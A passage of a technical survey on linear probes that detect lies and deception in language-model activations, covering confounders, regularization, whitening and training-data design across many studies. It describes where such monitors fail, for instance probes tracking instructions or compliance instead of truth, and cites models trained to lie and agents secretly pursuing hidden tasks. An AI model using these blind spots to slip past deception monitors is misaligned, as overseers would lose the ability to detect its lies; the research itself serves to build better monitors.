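The role-play test used 26 scenarios, each with and without an incentive to lie. In one scenario, an estate agent who needs a sale knows about hidden termites. Nobody told the model to lie. One of the researchers sorted the replies by hand and kept 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. Slides for the conference version of *Truth is Universal* give a slightly revised accuracy of 93.8%.

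Both methods were trained on negated statements, so negation alone can't account for the gap of 16 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the training on different random samples, the accuracy of logistic regression on the lies varied with a standard deviation of 8 points, compared with 2 for their own classifier. That suggests several directions still fit the training data, and that logistic regression learned different ones from different samples. Some of those directions probably rely on features specific to one topic, because a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities after the researchers removed both **t**_G and **t**_P from the activations.

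The test was also small, and it used only the first sentence of each reply. The general direction could be a mixture that reverses under some change absent from the data, such as a switch to French, and Bürger accepts that nobody can rule this out. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth probes transfer much less well, even within a single domain, when a statement takes a few more steps to evaluate.

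### When the more salient feature fits less well

In the cases so far, both features fitted the training labels. Researchers who study shortcut learning ("shortcut" is their term for a confounder) also study what happens when the more salient feature is the worse predictor.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built a task with a stable feature that always equaled the label and a shortcut that agreed with it 90% of the time. The shortcut's values were ten times as large as the stable feature's, and another 298 dimensions held random noise. A linear model trained by logistic regression on 1,000 examples got every training example right, but its accuracy fell below 40% on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A model that used only the stable feature would have scored 100% on both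 datasets.

The cause is again the preference for small weights. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut changes the score as much as a weight of 1 on the stable feature. The shortcut alone gets about 100 training examples wrong, but the model can memorize these exceptions using small weights on the 298 dimensions of noise, and the total is still smaller than the weight the stable feature would need. The memorized noise is useless on new data, where the model got only about 30% of the exceptions right.

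If scale is part of the cause, removing differences in scale should help. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) rescaled activations to vary equally in every direction before fitting linear probes, and found that the probes relied less on spurious features.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict this. It distinguishes predictivity, how reliably a feature indicates the label, from availability, how easily a model can extract the feature. Multiplying a feature's values by a larger number makes the feature more available. Nonlinear networks often relied on the more available feature even when it was less predictive, but linear models showed little bias toward it. The researchers also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that availability makes no difference in linear networks.

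The two results are compatible because the data differ. In the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, neither feature agreed with the label more than 90% of the time and the inputs contained nothing else, so no linear model could fit all 3,200 training examples. In that situation there is a single best set of weights, and multiplying a feature by ten divides its best weight by ten and leaves the predictions unchanged. In the task that Puli and colleagues built, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the preference for small weights determines which one the model learns. A probe with 5,120 weights and a few hundred examples can usually fit its training data in many ways too, so salience matters even though the probe is linear. For monitors with nonlinear layers, a larger training set may not remove the bias, which grew with network depth in the experiments.

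A preference for large margins is not the only way a shortcut can win. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks that minimize squared error on examples grouped into clusters. Most examples belong to clusters with the shortcut, and a few belong to clusters where it fails. If the clusters' means are at right angles to each other, the weight on a cluster's direction has the size

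*πm* / (*v* + *πm*²)

where *π* is the cluster's share of the examples, *m* the length of its mean vector, and *v* the average variance within clusters. Take *m* = 1 and compare a cluster that holds 45% of the examples with one that holds 5%. When *v* is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so the rare examples count almost as much as the common ones. When *v* is 0.5, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09. A developer who adds a few conversations in which the model lies without being told to may therefore correct a probe much less than expected if the activations are noisy.

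Puli and colleagues propose training methods that push all examples towards the same margin. In their task, a model that relies on the shortcut gives larger margins to the examples where the shortcut is right, so equal margins force it to rely on the stable feature. This works only if the two features disagree on some training examples, and they never do in the English-only deception data. Every answer already has the same margin under the mixed probe, so equalizing the margins would leave the XOR's weight unchanged.

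## What does regularization change?

When the training data are all in English, the smallest weights that fit them mix deception with the XOR of deception and French, in proportion to their saliences. A penalty on large weights favors small weights even when the activations are noisy and no perfect fit exists. Its effect on the mixture depends on its type (L1 or L2), its strength, and how the developer scales the activations.

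### The cost of reading an XOR

The toy network in *Compressed Computation*, mentioned earlier, shows why an XOR can take more weight to read than either of its inputs. Its author, Adam Newgas, trained a layer of ReLU neurons to support the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, only a few of which were on at once. After training, each neuron gave every input one of just two weights. Typical values were 0.1, for about three quarters of the inputs, and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs *v*₁ and *v*₂, the neurons therefore fall into four classes:

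| Class | Weights on *v*₁ and *v*₂ | Share of neurons | Output: neither on | Only *v*₁ on | Only *v*₂ on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.1, −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | −0.25, 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | −0.25, −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs include a constant of 0.05 and leave out the other 98 inputs, which Newgas treats as noise. A linear readout gives each class a total weight, and these totals reproduce *v*₁ and the XOR exactly:

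*v*₁ = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C

XOR = (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C

The first formula gives 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 when only *v*₁ is on and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 when only *v*₂ is on. The paper prints this formula with B1 and B2 swapped, so the printed version reads *v*₂ instead, but the error doesn't affect the size of the weights.

The L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares) is 6.8 for *v*₁ and 16.3 for the XOR. The L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) is 13.3 for *v*₁ and 26.7 for the XOR. Both penalties therefore favour the single input.

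These figures treat each class as one unit, but a real probe has a separate weight for each neuron. Splitting a class's weight among its neurons reduces the sum of squares, but the reduction is smaller for classes with fewer neurons, and the XOR relies most on class C, which has the fewest. With per-neuron weights, the XOR probe therefore needs 3.5 times the L2 norm of the single-input probe, up from 2.4 times. The L1 ratio stays at 2 because splitting a weight doesn't change the sum of absolute values.

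According to a footnote in the paper, L1 may reverse the preference for some proportions of positive and negative weights. Without noise, the L1 ratio is exactly 2 whenever the negative weight is large enough to keep a neuron off even when its other input is on. A reversal would have to come from smaller negative weights or from interference from the other inputs.

All this applies to a readout that must be right in all four cases. A probe trained only while *v*₂ is off is trained on two cases, and the smallest weights that separate them point along the difference between the two activations. When *v*₂ is on, the gap between the probe's scores for *v*₁ on and *v*₁ off is 87% as large, so the probe still ranks them correctly. But its scores also rise. If the threshold is halfway between the two training scores, the score when only *v*₂ is on is almost exactly at the threshold.

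### Quiet directions and strong signals

Classifiers give more weight to directions with little noise, as noted earlier, and a penalty weakens that preference. Ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with an L2 penalty of strength λ, shows this most clearly. For two equally common classes, its weights point along

*w* = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹δ

where δ is now the difference between the two class means, Σ is the covariance of the noise within each class, and *I* is the identity matrix. If the noise in each direction is independent, each weight is proportional to the signal divided by the noise variance plus λ. When λ is small, quiet directions get large weights even if their signal is weak. When λ is much larger than the noise variances, those variances hardly matter, and *w* approaches the direction of a difference-of-means probe.

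Suppose the target has class means at ±1 with noise variance 1, and the XOR has class means at ±0.3 with noise variance 0.04. The XOR has a smaller gap between its means, but less noise relative to that gap. The target contributes 1/(1 + λ) to the average score, and the XOR contributes 0.09/(0.04 + λ). At λ = 0 these are 1 and 2.25, so the probe is usually wrong once the XOR flips. The two contributions are equal at about λ = 0.055, and above that the target's is larger.

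| λ | Accuracy on training-like data | After the XOR flips | After the confounder flips, roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 24% | 76% |
| 0.055 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 90% | 74% | 26% |
| 1 | 88% | 79% | 21% |
| very large | 86% | 82% | 18% |

The last column swaps the roles, making the target the weak, clean signal and the confounder the strong, noisy one. Strong regularization now hurts transfer. A developer who tunes λ on data like the training data would pick 0 in both situations, which gives the best transfer in one and the worst in the other. The developer can't tell from the training data which situation applies.

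Knowing which confounders are likely can help the developer choose the penalty's strength. By-product XORs tend to be weak, so a strong penalty should protect against them. But a conversation's topic or tone can be a much stronger signal than deception, and a strong penalty may then make the probe rely more on topic or tone.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove that tuning the penalty on data like the training data can also make it too strong. They study linear regression in which the label depends only on a core feature, and a spurious feature correlates with the core feature. To measure reliance on the spurious feature, they replace the core feature with an unrelated one and check whether the output still correlates with the original label. In their example, a truck replaces a boat on a blue background, and a model that relies on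 the background still tends to predict "boat".

In Bombari and Mondelli's setting, the spurious feature adds nothing once the core feature is known. With no penalty and more examples than dimensions, reliance on the spurious feature is zero on average. The λ that gives the lowest error on data like the training set lies in a range where this reliance is positive and still rising with λ. In the ridge example, by contrast, λ = 0 could be the worst choice because the target was noisy and the XOR added information about the label.

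Their result for λ = 0 doesn't extend to the small datasets that developers often use for probes. Their formula replaces λ with a larger effective penalty τ. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, τ stays above zero even as λ approaches zero. For 500 examples in 5,120 dimensions of equal variance, τ is about nine times that variance. This number is only illustrative, because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. But a probe fitted to a few hundred examples is heavily regularized even if its developer sets the penalty to zero.

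### L1 depends on the axes

An L2 penalty treats all directions alike. Rotating the whole activation space would rotate the fitted probe with it and leave its scores unchanged. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the probe's weights on individual entries, so the fitted probe depends on whether the features line up with those entries.

Suppose they do, with no noise, and that the target has salience 1 on the first entry and an XOR has salience 0.5 on the second. The weights with the smallest L2 norm that give a training margin of 1 are (0.8, 0.4), and the probe keeps 60% of that margin when the XOR flips. Minimizing the L1 norm instead puts all the weight on the stronger signal, giving (1, 0), so the probe keeps its full margin.

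The same property is dangerous when the confounder is slightly stronger. If the XOR has a salience of 1.1, the L2 probe ends up slightly on the wrong side, at −10% of its training margin, while the L1 probe uses only the XOR and ends up at −100%.

L1 loses its advantage if the features don't line up with the entries. If we rotate the first example by 45 degrees, each entry holds an equal mixture of target and XOR. L1 then puts all its weight on the entry where the two add up, and only 33% of the margin remains after the flip. With L2, 60% still remains.

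In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes to tell factual from hallucinated answers and used an L1 penalty to rank the entries of the activations. The top 200 entries, about 5% of the total, recovered 98% of the full probe's AUROC. But 100 entries chosen at random still reached an AUROC of 0.840, and when they repeated the ranking on five overlapping portions of the data, the five lists of top 20 had only 4 entries in common. This suggests that the signal is spread over many entries. If so, an L1 probe on raw activations is unlikely to isolate a single feature. Some researchers therefore first convert activations into features that are easier to interpret, and fit sparse probes to those.

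### Rescaling the activations

As the shortcut experiment showed, features with large values need only small weights, so a penalty favours them. Developers often remove such differences in scale by standardizing activations, subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) standardize in *Grounding Probes* because the penalty would otherwise be effectively weaker on high-variance entries, whether or not they are useful.

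Standardizing also changes which signals are strong. In the ridge example, it divides the target by 1.41 and the XOR by 0.36, so their signals become 0.71 and 0.83. The XOR is now both stronger and cleaner, and after it flips, accuracy never exceeds 39% at any penalty, compared with 82% for a strong penalty on the original activations. When the target and the XOR swap roles, standardizing helps, and accuracy never falls below 61%.

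Whitening goes further by also removing correlations between entries, so that activations vary equally in every direction. The ridge formula then gives the direction Σ⁻¹δ for every λ. The probe in the example gets 24% right after the flip at every penalty strength, or 76% with the roles swapped. Whitening removes any advantage a feature had from its variance, so only the ratio of signal to noise affects the fitted direction.

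Whitening can help or hurt a probe. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* found that it made probes rely less on spurious features. But when Lee and colleagues whitened activations before fitting an L2-regularized logistic regression, AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790 on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They attribute the drop to whitening amplifying low-variance directions, which contain mostly noise. The two results are compatible because the first concerns reliance on spurious features and the second concerns performance on familiar data.

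Penalty strengths from different papers are comparable only if the activations were on the same scale. Common software sets the penalty through *C*, where a smaller *C* means a stronger penalty. A *C* of 0.001 is a strong penalty, and the usual default is 1.

### Logistic regression or difference of means?

Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression can miss a feature's direction even when the training data contain no confounder. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. Variation in the unrelated feature then shifts an activation's position along the truth direction. Logistic regression compensates by tilting its weights away from the unrelated feature, while the difference of means still points along the truth direction.

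The tilt helps on data like the training data, where it cancels interference from the unrelated feature, but it may not help on data where that feature varies differently. Marks and Tegmark therefore multiply the difference of means by Σ⁻¹ when they test on the same kind of data, and leave it uncorrected when they test on other datasets. They also prove that, with unlimited data and Gaussian noise that is the same in both classes, logistic regression finds exactly the corrected direction, Σ⁻¹δ. Under these conditions, the ridge formula gives the logistic regression direction at λ = 0 and approaches the difference-of-means direction when λ is very large.

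In their transfer tests, the difference of means and logistic regression did about equally well on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, and logistic regression did better on the 7-billion one. When they shifted the models' activations, the difference of means did far better in the 13-billion-parameter model, as described earlier, but not in the 70-billion one. There, with probes trained on the same plain statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.58 and logistic regression 0.55 at making false statements pass as true. At making true statements pass as false, the difference of means scored 0.89 and logistic regression 0.99.

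Newer comparisons disagree about which method transfers better. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained several kinds of probe on the same data from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table gives AUROC for probes at 20% and 66% of the model's depth:

| Test set | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Told to convince the user of something false about itself | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.62, 0.44 |
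| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.44, 0.50 |
| Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in harmful contexts | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.62, 0.31 |
| Denies having hazardous knowledge | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.14, 0.19 |

Logistic regression is clearly better on the first set, and the two methods hardly differ on the others. On the last set, both methods usually rank lies below honest answers, which suggests that the training data is a likelier cause than the method.

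*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found the opposite advantage in medical question answering. When probes were trained on textbook-style text, the difference of means beat L2-regularized logistic regression by an average of 0.070 AUROC on the style of writing furthest from a textbook. The paper concludes that the L2 penalty made logistic regression fit the textbook data too closely. The ridge formula suggests the reverse. A very strong L2 penalty produces the difference of means, even though the paper calls that probe "unregularised" because it has no penalty term. A stronger penalty should therefore bring logistic regression closer to the probe that did better.

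### How much does penalty strength matter in practice?

Changing the penalty strength can change a probe's direction almost completely with little effect on its training accuracy. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic regression truth probes to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with no penalty and with three strengths of penalty. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%. Of the 30 features with the most weight in the unpenalized probe, 23 were also in the top 30 under the weakest penalty, 18 under the middle one and 4 under the strongest (Jaccard similarities of 0.62, 0.43 and 0.07). The researchers dropped logistic regression from their main analysis because the features the probe relied on depended on the choice of penalty.

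Their result shows that the penalty can change a probe's direction, but not whether the new direction transfers better. Most other studies of penalty strength evaluate probes only on data like the training data, where a stronger penalty than the default often helps. Lee and colleagues swept *C* on one model and found that 0.001 worked best on all three of their datasets. Their tuned logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.952 across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.928 without a penalty and 0.834 for the difference of means.

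An intermediate ridge penalty works better here than either extreme. A very large penalty gives the difference of means, which ignores the noise, while a probe with no penalty has to estimate the noise's structure in about 4,000 dimensions from limited data. A method that uses Σ⁻¹δ with a simplified estimate of Σ reached 0.920, closing 73% of the gap between the difference of means and the tuned probe.

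Rathmayr and colleagues found a larger effect in probes that read an AI-written answer and predict whether its source documents support it. With the default penalty and 15,090 training examples, one probe reached a training AUROC of 0.9995, but test AUROC ranged from 0.786 to 0.851 across the models probed. Tuning the penalty over 11 values raised this range to 0.886–0.900. Keeping the default penalty but limiting the probe to the 512 directions of greatest variance worked almost as well. A strong penalty shrinks the scores and pulls the predicted probabilities towards 0.5, so a monitor's threshold may need to be reset after tuning.

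Neither study shows that the tuned penalty helps on unfamiliar data. Rathmayr and colleagues tested the 512-direction version on another benchmark, where AUROC ranged from 0.643 to 0.943 depending on the task and model, but they did not repeat the penalty sweep there. Lee and colleagues learned a difference-of-means direction from prepared answers and tested it on answers the model had generated itself, where AUROC was 0.477. A very strong penalty leads to the same direction, so more regularization alone is unlikely to fix this poor transfer.

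Similar gaps remain for probes that target attacks and deception. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) varied *C* from 0.001 to 100 in probes for malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input, but used the same training and test split throughout. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which covers deception and sabotage, tuned weight decay, a method that shrinks all weights slightly at each training step. Every type of probe in the study had its lowest validation loss without weight decay, but as the ridge example shows, the setting that does best on familiar data can be the worst for transfer. Weight decay also differs from an L2 penalty under the optimizers that the study used, so the result is weak evidence about L2.

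Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained deception probes on simple facts and compared 2,000 of them on samples from three other deception datasets, so the comparison measured transfer. They tuned the L2 penalty and report that λ = 1 worked best on standardized activations. Their analysis of what drives performance doesn't include the penalty, so the size of its effect is unknown. In that analysis, the wording of the instructions to be honest or deceptive in the training examples explained 70.6% of the variation between probes, while the choice of layer, facts and tokens together explained less than 6%.

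## How does the training data decide what the probe tracks?

A labelled example is evidence against a candidate feature only if either the feature or the target behaviour is present without the other. If the two always occur together in the training data, the probe learns a mixture of them, as described earlier. To stop the probe from tracking a confounder, a developer has to find or write examples where only the confounder or only the behaviour is present, and label them by whether the behaviour is present.

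Compliance with instructions is a common confounder in deception data. When a prompt asks for a fact, a true statement complies with the request and a false one doesn't. The two features part when a prompt demands a wrong answer. Suppose each feature is +1 or −1, the two lie along perpendicular directions, and they are equally salient:

| Example | Truth | Compliance | Score if trained on the first two rows | Score if trained on all four |
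|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a fact, states a true one | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Asked for a fact, states a false one | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Told to answer wrongly, answers correctly | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Told to answer wrongly, answers wrongly | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The smallest weights that fit the first two rows with a margin of 1 are (½, ½), which leave the probe at chance on the other two. The smallest weights that fit all four rows with that margin are (1, 0). The weight on compliance stays at 0 however salient compliance is, because any other value would lower the margin of one pair of rows, and the probe would need extra weight on truth to make up for it. However, a small group of examples like the last two rows has less influence when the activations are noisy.

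### When two labels are identical

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing" and tests its effect with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. In ally conversations, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. In rival conversations they are always opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1.

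Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward until it lied in every rival conversation tested. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival ones, while a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000. The extra data could explain part of the improvement, since the second probe had about 700 examples and the first about 350. The second probe may also be reading a copy of the prompt, which states the bit. When an instructed version of the model had to infer the bit from a comparison, a probe trained on both kinds still reached 1.000, but only from layer 24 on.

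Aliased data doesn't always produce a backwards probe. In two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In another test, Jayabahu trained two probes on ally conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, using a different system prompt for each. Both classified held-out ally conversations perfectly, but on the same set of rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

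The labels on the training conversations also have to suit the probe's purpose. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) paired true and false statements with a prompt telling Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be a dishonest person. They labelled the true statements as lies, because the user expects false ones. Probes trained on ordinary facts scored about 0.55 on this set, close to chance, and a probe trained only on this set scored about 0.28 on ordinary facts. A probe trained on all their datasets together did well on all of them.

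The joint probe shows that one linear direction can fit all these labels. That direction can't track truth alone, because it has to rank false statements as the honest ones whenever the prompt asks for dishonesty. Labelling the same conversations by truth would have pushed the probe toward the opposite ranking. A developer therefore has to decide what counts as a lie before writing the examples meant to isolate it.

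### Lies told in character

Role-play makes it difficult to decide what counts as a lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) say that a model lies when it contradicts what its default assistant believes, even if the statement fits the character it is playing. They define the default belief as whatever the model says consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, which they checked by sampling five answers to every question. They chose this definition because the user reads the same falsehood whether or not the model is in character.

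Others would label some of these statements differently. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. They warn that a model playing a role may sincerely adopt the character's belief, and then it isn't lying by their definition.

The dataset of von Klinski and colleagues has 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each character has about 100 questions that it gets wrong. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the default assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses. A language model filtered the responses, and one of the researchers checked the rest by hand.

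In this form the data has an obvious confounder, because all the true answers follow the assistant's prompt and all the false ones follow a character's. So the researchers also placed both answers after the character's prompt, as if the model had given them there, and called this "shared-persona prefill". The prompt then no longer predicts the label, but likelihood and compliance are now negatively correlated with truth, because the true answer is less likely in this context and breaks character.

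Three further test sets each set truth against one suspected confounder:

- For likelihood, the model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After many rounds of wrong answers, another wrong answer is more likely than a correct one.
- For persona belief, the system prompt describes someone called Nora who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. It leaves the model free to agree or disagree with Nora.
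- For compliance, the prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct sum comes in round brackets and a wrong sum in square ones. Other examples swap the brackets.

The researchers rebuilt nine linear probes from earlier work. The table shows four of them and a new one, tested on Llama 3.3 70B. The RepE probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who reported AUROCs above 0.96 for probes of this type in some deception scenarios. Cooney and colleagues designed the follow-up probe, which reads the activations at the model's yes or no when it is asked "Did you lie?" after an answer.

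| Probe | What differs between its training classes | Own prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepE | Instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up | Instruction to be honest or deceptive, and the resulting answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | True or false reply to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
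| Factual statements in chat format | True or false statement, plain or negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe | As above, plus answers that disobey or obey an order to be wrong | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The two probes that learned from instructions do worst when the prompt is the same for both answers. We would expect this of the RepE probe, because its training data contains the same statements in both classes, so it could only learn to tell the instructions apart. The follow-up probe ranks most pairs backwards. Both probes work when the two answers follow the default assistant's prompt instead, with AUROCs of 0.819 and 0.991. Inserting answers that the model didn't write in that context therefore can't be the main cause of the poor results.

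The DolusChat probe hardly changes, and its training prompts never revealed the label. It has the largest training set in the comparison, with 129,776 responses, yet it does worse on compliance than any other probe. Those responses evidently didn't include enough examples where a true reply breaks an instruction.

Truth and the confounder always disagree on these sets, so an AUROC near 0 shows only that the confounder contributes more to the probe's score than truth does, not that the probe ignores truth. With little noise, a probe that weights compliance slightly above truth could score almost as badly as one that uses compliance alone.

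The bracket test is also a poor guide to role-play. Of the nine older probes, the two that held up best under the shared prompt, the DolusChat and factual-statement probes, scored only 0.032 and 0.105 on it. These probes evidently respond differently to obeying a formatting rule and staying in character, though both are forms of compliance. Changing the training data gives better evidence about the cause.

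### Forced-opposite examples

The new probe's training data includes what von Klinski and colleagues call "forced-opposite" questions. For example, the system prompt orders the model to answer "No" whatever the question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The dataset includes both possible answers, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive (the last two rows of the table at the start of this section). The models assign more than 99% of the probability to the obedient wrong answer, so these examples also separate truth from likelihood. Forced-opposite questions make up a third of the training data, and plain and negated statements make up the rest.

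The new probe scored at least 0.900 on the role-play data in all three models, with or without the shared prompt. The researchers acknowledge that the perfect scores on the three confounder sets are less impressive, because they designed the training data to remove those confounders. The role-play result is more informative because no character appears in the training data.

An ablation, which adds the changes one at a time, shows how much each contributed on Llama 3.3 70B:

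| Version | Own prompts | Shared character prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements, read at the last word | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the end-of-turn token instead | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Chat format added | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Forced-opposite questions added | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

On this model, reading a different token accounted for most of the improvement in role-play, and the forced-opposite questions removed the compliance problem. The data mattered much more on Gemma 4, where the chat-format version scored 0.215 under the shared prompt and the final probe scored 0.988. The final probe's training data also included an extra topic, chemical symbols, but that topic made almost no difference on Llama.

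Even with the forced-opposite questions, the probe could be tracking at least one feature other than truth. A true answer complies when the prompt asks for a fact and disobeys when the prompt demands a wrong answer, so the XOR of "complies" and "told to answer wrongly" matches truth on every training example. In the bracket test, no prompt demands a wrong answer, so the XOR reduces to compliance, and a probe that relied on it would rank the answers backwards. The new probe's perfect score makes it unlikely that it relies on the XOR.

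Gemma 4 also gave a result that none of the three confounders explains. The follow-up probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder sets but only 0.171 under the shared character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that they have not found every confounder. The probe may track what the character would call a lie, since a flat-earther who calls the Earth round contradicts their own belief. Nora's single private belief may be too weak a test of that.

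### Does more variety help?

The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation among the 2,000 probes that Natarajan and colleagues compared. The wording had this much effect because they put the same factual statement in both classes, after an honest instruction in one and a dishonest instruction in the other. They also dropped the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't use whether the statement turned out to be true.

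Every fact appears in both classes, so swapping the facts for others does not separate the instruction from the intention to deceive. The choice of facts explained only 2.5% of the variation. The classes differ only in the instruction, so rewording it changes what the labels describe. The instruction's wording explained 71.0% of the variation on Llama 3.3 70B.

Natarajan and colleagues infer that their probes detect the intent to deceive. The results fit a probe for the instruction to deceive equally well, because the intent and the instruction always occur together in the training data. One of their examples suggests that the standard probe tracks the instruction. A model playing a Boeing spokesperson had to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out, but it answered truthfully about software faults in the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe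 for non-compliance would make the same mistake. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies classified the answer correctly.

They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe trained on the standard pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate samples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset after seeing the results raised the mean to 0.797.

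The larger figure is what matched probes could gain, but it is somewhat inflated because the highest of 16 noisy scores is partly luck. Luck doesn't explain all of it, since the probe that scored best on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, against 6% by chance. Knowing in advance which probe to use is harder. On synthetic data for each type of deception, the matching probe was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases.

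Probes trained on a dataset's own examples scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained the information, but the standard training data led the probe to learn the wrong direction.

Cooney and colleagues didn't see these gains when they trained the standard kind of probe on the more varied instruction pairs and tested it on lies induced by a wide range of prompts. Median balanced accuracy was 0.84 with the original pair and 0.81 with the varied ones. The varied pairs improved accuracy on ten models and reduced it on nineteen. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B. Some of the losses may be due to a worse threshold rather than a worse direction.

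A likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the variety doesn't remove the main confounder. The dishonest instruction still goes with the positive label in every instruction pair, however many pairs a dataset contains.

*Telling FIBS* describes a dataset of 163,016 conversations that varies the answers as well. Most of its examples begin with an honest or deceptive answer, followed by a question such as whether that answer was accurate, and end with the model replying yes or no. "Yes" is honest after an honest answer and a lie after a deceptive one, and "no" is the reverse. Because the data includes all four combinations, a probe can't get the label from the first answer alone or the final reply alone.

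The researchers also controlled for conversation length and the number of messages. Where a model had written its own lies, they added examples it hadn't written, so that the probes couldn't use authorship to predict the label. Their probes got better at detecting AI agents secretly pursuing a second task when trained on more examples from each of the dataset's 28 families. This is consistent with Cooney and colleagues' result, because the dataset separates more features and several of the probes are much more complex than a linear probe.

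### How many examples are enough?

Probes for some concepts need very little data. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the conversations from prompts that described the kinds of conversation the probes would be tested on.

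On Gemma-3-27B, using 80 conversations instead of 590 lowered the AUROC by 0.007 to 0.024 for high-stakes situations and by 0.013 to 0.055 for harmful replies. For instructions, the drop was 0.076 to 0.208, depending on which model wrote the data.

For every concept, a probe needs few examples of each kind of conversation. It made half of its eventual gain on a given kind from a median of 7 to 11 synthetic examples of that kind. The concepts differ in how much examples of one kind help with the others, which Checkervarty calls coverage. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instructions. For instance, training on unjustified refusals does little to help a probe detect replies that ignore a new document.

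Poor coverage increases the amount of mixed data a probe needs. If a concept has *K* kinds and *T* is the AUROC on the other kinds, Checkervarty estimates the increase as

*R* = 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

*R* is 1 when one kind covers all the others (*T* = 1), and *K* when it doesn't help with them at all (*T* = 0.5). The estimate is 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.02 = 1.1 for the four kinds of high-stakes conversation and 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3 for the six kinds of instruction failure. The measured values were about 1 and 5. The estimate was within a factor of two in 20 of 27 comparisons, so it is useful mainly for a rough budget.

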